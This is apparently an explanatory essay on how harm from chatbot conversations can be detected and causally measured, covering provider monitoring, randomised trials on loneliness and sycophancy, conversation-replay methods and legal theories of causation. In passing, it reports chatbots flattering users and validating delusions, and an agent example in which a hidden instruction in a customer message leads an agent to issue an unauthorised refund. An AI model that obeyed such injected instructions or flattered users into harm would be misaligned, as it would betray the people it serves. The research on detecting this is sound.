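OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations. At the time, classifiers blocked individual replies that went against the model's safety training, and ChatGPT suggested breaks during very long sessions. A small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

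OpenAI has since described checks that cover more than one reply. In April 2026, it said that automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave, and that trained staff then assess flagged accounts, considering the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. OpenAI reports that its May 2026 updates, which introduced safety summaries, improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the rates before or after, so the remaining failure rate is unknown.

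Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run during a conversation and can add instructions to steer Claude's next reply or, in a few cases, stop it from answering. For cyber misuse and Claude's ability to operate a computer, Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together. This can reveal behaviour that breaks Anthropic's rules only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. The method resembles reading everything an account has done, but Anthropic describes it as a way to catch misuse, not to protect the user.

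For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic uses a classifier that scans active conversations on Claude.ai and displays a banner with sources of help. According to its published protocol, Anthropic also assesses concerns reported by users and third parties. An unneeded banner does a user little harm, so Anthropic can tolerate many false alarms. Banning an account or calling the police after a false alarm is much more serious, which is why OpenAI has people review such cases first.

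Human reviewers also have to decide where to set thresholds. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that the company's system had detected the account of the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Reviewers banned the account in June 2025 but saw no credible and imminent planning, so they did not tell the police. OpenAI found the person's second account only after the perpetrator's name became public. O'Leary wrote that under its revised criteria the company would now refer the first account to the police, and promised to reassess the detection thresholds periodically. Anyone who judges the original decision today knows what happened next, so a fair review would have to mix that account with others that reviewers banned at the time whose owners hurt nobody.

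Nearly all of this monitoring looks for suicide, violence or deliberate misuse. OpenAI comes closest to covering slower harms by measuring emotional reliance on the chatbot, which it estimates from live conversations and has added to its standard tests for new models. None of these statements describes a live check for poor decisions that a chatbot has gradually encouraged, and the alarms they do describe would detect nothing in the office manager's conversations.

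## Can the effect of a whole conversation be measured?

A score describes a conversation but doesn't measure its effect on the user. Measuring that effect requires comparing what happened with a counterfactual: what would have happened if some part of the conversation had been different. For the office manager, that part could be the chatbot, its first reply, the forecast or the entire exchange, and the effect may differ depending on which one is changed.

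In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) separate these possibilities into several estimands, the exact causal quantities that a study aims to measure. They write about political experiments, but their framework fits any conversation with a chatbot.

### Users help to produce the conversations they receive

In their main example, researchers randomly assign people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot and later ask what they think of democratic institutions. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the uncivil one, which opens both conversations the same way. The therapist soon steers the chatbot towards civility, and an outside reader would find little rudeness in the transcript. The troll answers with an insult, and the exchange escalates.

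The researchers can safely compare everyone assigned to the uncivil chatbot with everyone assigned to the civil one because the assignment was random. They can't safely compare people who had rude conversations with people who had polite ones. Whatever leads people to provoke a chatbot may also make them distrust democratic institutions, even if they never use a chatbot. The logs of harmed users have the same problem, since a user who was already close to a delusion may have drawn more delusional replies from the chatbot.

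A design identifies an effect if it would reveal the effect's true size given enough participants. What randomisation can identify depends on the estimand:

| Effect of | In the office manager's case | What randomisation identifies | What must also hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment to a chatbot | Giving her one chatbot instead of another | The average effect of everything that differs between the two | One person's assignment doesn't affect another person's outcome |
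| The chatbot's policy | Using a rule that returns to unanswered questions | The average effect of one policy compared with another | The policy stays the same during the study and doesn't depend on other users' conversations |
| An opening message | Greeting her with a warning about new businesses | The average effect of that exact message | The same as for assignment |
| A later message | Asking about the trial before writing the letter | The effect at that point, if researchers randomise the reply there | Without such randomisation, the recorded history must account for everything that influenced both the reply and the outcome |
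| A feature, such as tone | Encouraging her less | Only the effect of the messages or policies that carry the feature | Nothing else that matters changes along with the feature |
| The realised conversation | Having these fourteen turns instead of others | Nothing directly, because researchers can't assign a whole conversation | People who had different conversations were otherwise alike |

A chatbot's policy is the rule, set by its training and instructions, that turns the conversation so far into its next reply. Assigning participants to different chatbots can vary other things besides the policy, such as the chatbot's name or greeting. The policy also has to stay the same throughout the trial, which isn't guaranteed with a commercial product. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed between August and October 2025, so a long trial in those months might have tested two policies under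 one name.

Opening messages are easy to randomise when the chatbot speaks first, as it does in Fresh and Shin's example. Ordinary users write first, so even the chatbot's first reply depends on them.

To estimate the effect of later messages from transcripts alone, researchers must assume that two users with the same history but different next replies would have had the same prospects if they had received the same reply. Fresh and Shin doubt this, because a transcript may not capture a user's mood or changing beliefs. With a chatbot, the assumption is easier to defend than they suggest. A user's mood can affect the model's reply only through the context, so a researcher who has the full context has everything about the user that could have shaped the reply.

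The greater obstacle is that almost every long history is unique, which leaves nobody to compare the user with. Researchers can group similar histories, such as those that have been equally civil so far, but users within a group still differ in ways that may affect both the next reply and the outcome, so comparing them may still mislead. Researchers can also randomise a reply at chosen points in live conversations. This identifies the effect only at those points, and the same words may mean something different elsewhere. A chatbot's "I understand your concern" can sound sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after a series of dismissive replies.

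The effects of features such as tone are even harder to measure, because each message combines several features. An uncivil message may also be more emotional or seem less expert, so randomising the message doesn't isolate the effect of incivility. Adding up a feature over the conversation, which Fresh and Shin call dosage, comes closest to what accumulation means in the office manager's case. But the effect of dosage is also hard to isolate, because a user who receives thirty encouraging replies has probably also had a longer conversation and asked for more encouragement.

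If researchers randomly assign an uncivil policy and it makes some conversations ruder, they can sometimes estimate the effect of rudeness on the people whose conversations the policy changed. They would learn about people like the troll but not about people like the therapist. The method also requires that the policy affects the outcome only through rudeness and doesn't make any users' conversations more polite.

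### When distress is both a result and a cause

Suppose researchers want to know what each of two replies contributed. The user's distress after the first reply is partly caused by that reply, and it also influences the second reply and the final outcome. Fresh and Shin connect conversations to research on treatments given over time, including a 1986 paper by the statistician James Robins. He studied deaths among workers with long exposure to a hazard. Workers whose health suffers tend to leave their jobs, so those with the longest exposure can look deceptively healthy.

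An invented example with two replies shows the difficulty. Each reply either validates the user's fear or doesn't. Validation at the first reply raises the chance that the user becomes distressed from 20% to 60%. The probability of harm then depends on her distress and on the second reply:

| User after the first reply | Second reply doesn't validate | Second reply validates |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5% | 10% |
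| Distressed | 20% | 40% |

To find the risk for a given pair of replies, we weight these percentages by how many users would be calm or distressed:

| Replies that validate | Calculation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% | 8% |
| First only | 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% | 14% |
| Second only | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% | 16% |
| Both | 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% | 28% |

Validating in the first reply adds 6 percentage points of harm if the second reply doesn't validate and 12 if it does. Validating in only the second reply adds 8 points. Validating in both adds 20, which is more than the 14 points the replies add separately, so how to divide the total between them is a separate problem.

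Suppose an analyst has only the chat logs. A common way to make users comparable is to compare calm users only with calm users and distressed users only with distressed users. Among distressed users whose second reply didn't validate, 20% come to harm whether or not the first reply validated. The first reply also makes no difference in the other three combinations of distress and second reply. It therefore appears harmless, because it does harm only by causing distress, which the analyst has held fixed.

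Real data can mislead even more. Someone who becomes distressed without validation probably had another reason, such as several nights without sleep. If that reason also makes harm more likely, distressed users who received validation will look better off than those who didn't, and validation will seem to protect people.

Ignoring distress also gives the wrong estimate. Suppose the first reply validates half of all users, and the second validates 75% of distressed users but only 25% of calm ones. Harm then follows in 30% of conversations where the second reply validated the user and in about 8% of the others, a gap of 22 points. The true average effect of the second reply is 11 points. The rest of the gap arises because distressed users, who were already at greater risk, were validated more often.

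Robins's solution was to work through the sequence in order. The analyst estimates how the first reply changes distress, then how harm depends on the second reply at each level of distress, and combines the two estimates as in the table of totals. This gives the right answer if the analyst has measured everything that influenced both the replies and the harm. The estimate could be wrong if, for example, the chatbot's memory contained facts that the transcript doesn't show.

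Surveys suggest that the loop occurs among real users. A study reported by PsyPost questioned the same people several times. Those who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and those whose use had risen tended to report more isolation afterwards. In such data, loneliness is both a reason for using chatbots and a possible result.

Long gaps between surveys make the order of events harder to determine. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently through less contact with people. But during that year, a user could have lost friends, become unhappy and then turned to the chatbot. The study's statistical correction for the 63% who didn't return depends on assumptions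 about why they stayed away.

Randomly assigning policies at the start avoids most of these problems. Each group goes through its own sequence of replies and distress, and researchers compare only the final outcomes, so they don't have to reconstruct what influenced each reply. They can also test policies that react to the user. In the example, a chatbot that validates the first message but stops validating if the user becomes distressed would produce harm in 16% of conversations, compared with 28% if it validated both times (author's calculation).

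### Trials that compare chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early large trial of extended use, run by MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

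The March 2025 text reports that, after adjustment for daily time spent, people who used either voice chatbot ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who used the text chatbot. Adjusting for time is similar to holding distress fixed. The type of chatbot affected how long people talked, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice, so if a voice harmed people by keeping them talking, the adjustment would hide that harm. The abstract on the MIT Media Lab's website, under the title *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions.

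In a four-week trial of ChatGPT, people who talked to it for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. This doesn't show that talking longer caused these differences, because participants chose how long to talk and lonely people may have chosen to talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT helped or harmed people overall.

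*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) later examined a different outcome from the same trial. It found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences for whom to discuss personal issues with towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that varied the chatbot's policy much more precisely. The researchers assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", which meant warm, humorous and inclined to claim feelings and experiences. They set how relationship-seeking each version was with a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity at an adjustable strength. Participants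 talked with their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Compared with the colder versions, the relationship-seeking ones raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale and interest in future AI companionship by 5.8 points. They had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting rather than the warmest one. The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth, so a test with a single conversation would have been misleading about what people would think after a month.

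Belief in AI sentience appeared in many of the chat logs, and a month of conversations with a relationship-seeking version raised belief that AI is actually conscious by 4.9 points. In a separate trial of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. This suggests that repeated conversations can shift a belief when a single one doesn't, although the single conversation might have had an effect that wore off within the month. Most participants still didn't think AI was conscious.

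*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial that isolates sycophancy better than the other trials do. Its chatbots had the same instructions about tone, formatting and conversational style, and differed only in how they responded to users' views. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

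The researchers also asked why satisfaction fell. Sycophancy had made people feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and once the analysis controlled for that narrower gap, the remaining effect on satisfaction was no longer significant. The researchers properly treat this result as evidence about how sycophancy lowered satisfaction. Reading it as showing that sycophancy was harmless would repeat the mistake from the two-reply example. Even the proper use needs assumptions that randomisation doesn't supply, because the study didn't randomly assign how well understood people felt.

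Memory has had limited effects. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's received no personal information. Personalisation changed some attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information, but how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. The changes with repeated use don't come from a randomised comparison, since everyone had five sessions and the topic changed every day. Kirk and colleagues also varied memory and found mostly no effect.

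### Trials that compare a chatbot with something else

The largest trial, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), included a group that carried on as usual. French adults in the chatbot group were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. Their loneliness and depressive feelings rose, their life satisfaction fell, and they ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that half of the trial's 12,365 participants were in the chatbot group, and that this group also spent less time in person with friends and family.

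This is strong evidence that asking people to have such conversations made them lonelier on average. It doesn't identify the effect of any chatbot's policy, because participants picked their own tools. It also doesn't separate the effect of the replies from the effect of writing about one's problems every day, which might encourage brooding whoever answers. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may sometimes prolong rumination or reinforce grievances.

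UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which 296 new university students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, but there is no sign in this account that it did worse.

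Other studies have found no significant effect or some benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. A study of that size would detect an effect as small as the one in the sycophancy trial only about a quarter of the time (author's calculation, for a simple comparison of two equal groups). Knowledge at Wharton describes research in which people who talked to a friendly, empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes a day reported feeling less lonely over a week.

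These findings don't necessarily conflict. A chatbot can improve someone's mood for an evening and still reduce the time they spend with friends over a month. The trials also involve different comparisons, and a sycophantic chatbot might be worse than a neutral one but better than having nobody to talk to. Anyone who claims that a conversation caused harm therefore has to say what would have happened instead.

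A trial's results also depend on who takes part. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked 944 people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Only those who had chosen AI rated its support as better than a human's. Most trials assign chatbots to people who might never have sought one out, so their average results may not apply to the heavy users whose cases cause the most concern.

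### Why policies are the best place to start

Fresh and Shin conclude that policy effects are often the easiest to identify but also the most aggregated. Developers need to know these effects because they can choose only the policy that produces the chatbot's side of a conversation, not the whole conversation. A policy comparison also includes all the effects of the user and chatbot producing the conversation together, such as the extra reassurance that users seek from a chatbot that readily gives it.

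To study cases like the office manager's, researchers could recruit people who are considering a new business and randomly assign them to a chatbot that returns to untested assumptions or to one that doesn't. Six months later, they would count how many in each group had left their jobs before finding a paying customer. The trial would measure the effect of what the chatbot left out as well as the cumulative effect of what it said, and nobody would have to decide which reply should have contained the warning. None of the trials described here measured a decision of that kind.

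Trials are less useful for studying rare, serious harms. To detect a doubling of some harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 people, researchers would need about 47,000 participants, nearly four times as many as in the French trial (author's calculation, for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level). Researchers also have to protect participants. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues saw the model escalate the emotional content of some conversations, so they changed its instructions before the main trial. That was the right decision, but it means the main trial tested a safer chatbot than the pilot had.

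Even a perfect trial gives averages, which can hide different effects on individuals. In the two-reply example, validating both times raises harm from 8% to 28%. Of every 100 users, perhaps 8 would be harmed either way and validation harms another 20. Or perhaps validation harms 28 who would otherwise have been fine and protects 8 others who would have felt dismissed without it. Both cases produce the same two percentages, and the trial can't distinguish them because each user goes through only one version of the conversation.

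Kirk and colleagues' results raise the same difficulty with real people. About a quarter of their participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that a relationship-seeking model produces one more case for every 23 people than a relationship-avoiding one. In a group of 23, that means roughly six cases instead of five (author's calculation), but the trial does not show which of the six people would have avoided this pattern with the other model. Likewise, a trial of business advice would not show whether the office manager would have resigned anyway.

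## Can replaying a conversation show which reply mattered?

Researchers can rerun the chatbot's side of a conversation, although the person goes through it only once. They keep the transcript up to a chosen reply, change that reply, let the conversation continue, and compare the new ending with the original. DelusionEval's replays of harmed users' logs couldn't make this comparison because they left the history unedited and tested how other models would have answered it.

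### Turn Surgery

The most detailed use of this method on ordinary conversations comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They gave five models 627 tasks, such as maths problems, database queries and summaries, in two versions. In one, the model received the full instructions in a single message. In the other, a simulated user revealed them piece by piece over several turns. Every model scored lower in the second version, by 0.14 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

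To see whether the models' own earlier replies contributed to this, the researchers replaced all of them with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write only the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, because large effects in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. Scores for writing code fell by 0.13, perhaps because the deleted replies contained code that the model still needed.

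Turn Surgery changes one reply at a time:

1. Take a conversation in which the model did clearly worse than it had with the full instructions.
2. Keep everything before the chosen reply, and replace that reply with "Acknowledged".
3. Send the user's next recorded message and let the same model write a new reply. Continue until the recorded messages run out.
4. Score the new final answer with the original test and compare it with the original score.
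5. Go back to the original transcript and do the same for every other reply except the last.

The researchers chose 237 of the 977 qualifying conversations, spread across models and tasks, before seeing any results. In 151 of them (63.7%), at least one edit improved the score, but most single edits changed nothing and some made the answer worse. The distance between the edited reply and the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to the edit's effect, so a reviewer can't assume that the last replies mattered most.

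### How much of the improvement is chance?

The 63.7% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because each conversation had about six edits, and each edit gave the model another attempt at a task it had done badly. Models don't always write the same reply twice, even at their most repeatable setting. If rerunning a conversation had a 10% chance of improving the score, six independent reruns would improve it at least once in 47% of conversations, even if the edits had no effect (author's calculation). Li and colleagues reran the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations twice, and only 43 of these edits gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times.

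A fairer test compares the edited conversation with an unedited rerun. The researchers did this for 219 edits in 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B. They kept the chosen reply in one branch and replaced it with "Acknowledged" in the other, then had the model rewrite everything that followed in both.

| Effect of editing one reply | Compared with the recorded ending (237 conversations, five models) | Compared with an unedited rerun (40 conversations, one model) |
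|---|---|---|
| Better | 31.5% | 26% |
| No change | 57.6% | 58% |
| Worse | 10.8% | 16% |
| Average change in score | +0.148 | +0.085 |

The columns cover different conversations, and the percentages in the first weight each conversation equally, while those in the second weight each edit equally. The lower average in the second column still suggests that part of the original improvement came from trying again. The remaining improvement of 0.085 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.154, so editing a reply did help on average. But this control doesn't correct the 63.7%. It also can't show which of the 57 improvements were real, since 35 edits made the answer worse and some results in both groups were probably due to chance.

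Judging a single edit takes several reruns with the edit and several without it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used five of each to study failures by agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. It kept only failures that had seldom turned into successes when the agent was restarted at an early checkpoint. Even so, agents restarted at a random step, with the original action unchanged, succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the unedited reruns, a useless edit could have received credit for those successes.

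### What a fixed user leaves out

Turn Surgery explains failures at tasks, not harm to people. It studies final answers, which the model writes and a test can score, but the office manager's case ended in her resignation, which only she could bring about.

The method also keeps the user's recorded messages the same whatever the chatbot says. Li and colleagues state that their effects therefore exclude any change in how the user would have responded. That may matter little for a maths problem, but a reply can harm a user only by changing the user, and the method hides such harm, as holding distress fixed does. If a researcher edited the forecast so that the chatbot asked how many people had paid for a meal, the office manager's later messages would stay the same, as they would in DelusionEval. The edit would appear to have no effect, although the question might have kept her in her job.

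Keeping the user's messages fixed can also create effects that wouldn't occur in a real conversation. If the chatbot's reply is replaced with "Acknowledged", a next message thanking it for its encouragement makes little sense, and the model may respond to the mismatch. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, suggests reporting how likely the recorded continuation would have been after each edit. In one of Mahale's worked examples, the recorded continuation would have followed a changed step only one time in ten.

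Replacing a reply with "Acknowledged" also can't show the effect of an omission, because it tests what would have happened if the chatbot had said almost nothing. To find out whether a missing warning mattered, a researcher has to write the warning and insert it, and the result may depend on the wording.

Researchers can avoid the fixed user by asking only how one message changes the next reply. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied people who solved game puzzles with an AI coach and then similar puzzles alone. In the board game Othello, those who explained their thinking to the coach did better alone, and those who often asked for the solution did worse. These are only correlations, so the researchers also rewrote one of a participant's messages, kept the earlier conversation, the board and the coach the same,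 and compared the coach's next reply with and without the change.

Changing questions like "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would be a good move now?" raised the share of replies that gave away the best move from 46% to 94%. The reverse change lowered it from 94% to 74%. The comparison stops at the next reply, so nobody has to guess what the participant would have said afterwards. The effect appeared in all four models tested as the coach, though its size varied.

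That design supports a causal claim about one exchange, which is all Li, Bianchi and colleagues claim. They don't say that rewording the question would have changed how well anyone later played alone. Some of the edits were also larger than they look. Changing "What would you recommend now?" to "How did b7 turn out?" made the coach far more likely to describe the board, but these are different questions, so a different answer is to be expected.

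### Letting a simulated user react

A simulated user can supply the missing reaction to an edited reply. The researcher runs two branches from the same point, one with the original reply and one with the edited reply, and the simulated user responds to the chatbot in both.

Weilnhammer and colleagues replayed 482 SIM-VAIL conversations from the first reply that the judge had rated 7 or higher for concern. They continued each conversation once with that reply and once with a safer rewrite. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning after the rewrite, by an average of about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale over the next five exchanges, and the difference didn't clearly fade. In a separate test, replacing the user's preceding message with a calmer one also made the chatbot's reply safer, so both the user and the chatbot were contributing.

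An edit to one reply can therefore affect several later ones even when the user is free to respond. But the experiment still measured the chatbot's behaviour, not harm to a person. Every edited reply had also been bad enough to trigger an alarm, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone changes an acceptable reply in a conversation like the office manager's. The 0.4 points may also be slightly inaccurate. The judge read the earlier conversation along with each later reply, so the safer rewrite could have made it more lenient. The simulated user was instructed to provoke a failure, which could have made the two branches more alike again.

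A simulated user also introduces errors. If it complains too often in both branches, much of the excess cancels out when the researcher compares them, but a wrong reaction to the edit itself makes the comparison wrong.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) separated these two errors using 1,777 real conversations in which a chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while a simulated user played by GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both. Luna often answered a challenge with a message such as "I meant …". The size of this discrepancy depends on how those messages are counted, and it disappears if all of them count as pushback. Two Claude models pushed back far too often overall, but the difference between their rates after challenges and after endorsements was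 about right.

Luna mostly reacted to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a user's claim that an LLM judge considered incorrect, Luna objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one case it refuted the argument about black holes it was supposed to defend. A simulated user like this would be a poor stand-in for someone in a delusional spiral, because it would correct a false belief that the real user would probably keep. The replay would then underestimate how much the chatbot's agreement mattered.

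Li, Bianchi and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to simulate their puzzle players. Thinking aloud was associated with fewer direct answers from the coach among real players, but with more among simulated ones. This was one reason they chose to edit single messages from real people.

Checking a simulated user against the recorded conversation helps, but one that matches it may still react unrealistically to a different reply. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates people who use coding agents, tests both the match and the reaction. Its simulated users adapted best of those compared, yet they still asked for extra work that the real person never requested. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also found that simulated users give overly positive feedback, which could make an edit look more welcome than it would be. Even a realistic simulation of the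 office manager would produce a range of reactions from people like her, any of which she might have had.

### Where a failure shows and where it starts

Agents are easier to study than conversations with people because researchers can often restore the software to its earlier state, rerun the agent many times and check automatically whether it succeeded. Studies of agents show that it can be misleading to blame the step where a failure becomes visible.

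*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives an example in which a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund is the visible error, but the agent decided on it one step earlier. The office manager's resignation letter may be similar. It is the most striking reply in the transcript, but she had decided to resign before she asked for it.

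Reading the log does not reliably identify the decisive step. According to Shah, LLM judges found it in about 14% of cases in a well-known test. This is partly because the correct answer can be unclear. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 cases from that test and considered the human label uncertain in 14.

One alternative is to trace where a statement came from. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) starts with a phrase in a reply and measures which earlier turns the model drew on, usually from its attention weights, internal numbers that set how strongly it uses each part of the text. If one of those turns is also a reply, the method traces that reply back too, until it reaches something the user wrote or a tool was given. In one conversation, an airline agent tells a customer that insurance will cover a full refund. Ordinary one-step tracing leads to the previous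 message, which confirms a cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist reaches the customer's statement, five turns earlier, that the reason was their health. Across four models, repeated tracing raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

For the office manager, such a trace should lead from the forecast back to her own assumption of forty customers, which would help separate what she supplied from what the chatbot added. It wouldn't show that the forecast influenced her decision, and it couldn't trace a warning the chatbot never gave. Tang and colleagues tested the method on conversations involving tools and left ordinary dialogue to future work. Models produced the reference answers, so the scores measure agreement with a reconstructed source trail rather than with a known cause.

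Replay tests whether a step made a difference, but rerunning everything after that step can make it look important when it wasn't. If a researcher reruns a conversation from the chatbot's greeting, every later reply is generated again too, so the outcome may change even if the greeting had no effect. Shah therefore looks for the "point of commitment", the last step at which trying again still changes the outcome. The method found the planted decisive step in a small artificial example.

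Mahale shows that the point of commitment, where the outcome becomes fixed, is not always the step with the largest effect on the outcome. In a chain of four steps, the second looks up information and the fourth usually acts on it, while the first and third do nothing. Rerunning from the useless first step changes the outcome exactly as much, on average, as rerunning from the lookup. Shah's rule picks the fourth step as the point of commitment in all 60 trials. If the later steps reuse the random draws of the original run, the useless steps have no effect and the lookup has the largest one in 52 of the 60 trials. But an effect of zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing, because in about one run in ten the lookup's direct and indirect effects cancel out exactly.

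A successful repair doesn't prove where the failure started either. In one case from Canale and Soulis, an agent handling a customer's late deliveries failed because its email was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models each proposed one change, and these are some of the results:

| Proposed change | Successes with the change | Successes without it, from the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
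| Look up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change the amount of a refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Changes at two different steps helped, and neither step was necessarily the original mistake. In the same way, a blunt warning just before the resignation letter might have stopped the office manager even if the forecast had already convinced her to leave. The warning would have been a good remedy, but its success wouldn't show that the last reply had persuaded her.

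Ma and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from DoVer, which edits a step suspected of causing a failure and reruns the agent to check. DoVer turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. Several different edits could each repair the same failure, so they think looking for a single responsible step is often a mistake.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser standard, calling a step responsible if any of three proposed replacements leads to success. It repaired 42.7% of 1,299 failures this way. Allowing three attempts makes a chance success more likely, as in Turn Surgery. On three of the four sets of tasks, a model predicted whether the replacement would have worked, and nobody reran the remaining steps.

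All these methods can also miss replies that mattered. In the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" raised the score by 0.36 over an unedited rerun of the final answer. Most edits to a single reply changed nothing, but some of those replies may still have contributed, because the remaining replies could have been enough to produce the same failure.

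## How is causation divided when removing any one reply changes nothing?

Changing one reply may make no difference because the harm is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than enough causes. Suppose a user will act on a harmful plan if she receives at least twelve replies that support it. She receives fifteen, all equally encouraging, and acts. If any one of them had been neutral, she would still have received fourteen and acted. An analyst who tested the replies one at a time would find that none of them mattered, although the user would not have been harmed without them.

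### Four accounts of fifteen replies

Under the but-for test, something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, so none of the fifteen replies counts as a cause on its own. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that this test works only when there is no overdetermination. Its result is still correct for someone who can change just one reply. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the whole conversation had no effect. Removing any four replies would leave eleven and prevent the harm, so any four replies pass the test as a group.

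Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, proposed a more inclusive test. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, he built on the work of the philosopher J. L. Mackie and of the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, who had developed a nearly identical test. Wright's test defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and together sufficient for the harm, and the rest of the set would not be sufficient without it. Removing one reply from the full set of fifteen still leaves enough for the harm, so that set doesn't show that any reply is a cause. But any twelve replies are only just enough, and each reply belongs to some set of twelve, so all fifteen are causes.

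The NESS test determines whether each factor is a cause but doesn't assign weights to the causes. It also counts the user's wish to carry out the plan as a cause if she wouldn't have acted without it. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021), Wright treats causation, responsibility and liability as separate issues.

A third account, from Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, keeps the but-for idea but allows the analyst to change other parts of the story first. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, restate the definition, which has three conditions:

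1. The candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.
2. There is some change to the other circumstances under which removing the candidate would prevent the outcome. With the candidate left in, the outcome must still follow, even if the events between the two are held as they actually were.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

Chockler and Halpern then measure how far the candidate cause was from being decisive. If the analyst must change at least *k* other things before the outcome depends on it, its degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). In their example of an election won 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides before a sixth could change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, each of the six would have had a degree of 1. For the fifteen replies, three others must be removed before one becomes decisive, so each reply's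 degree is 1/4.

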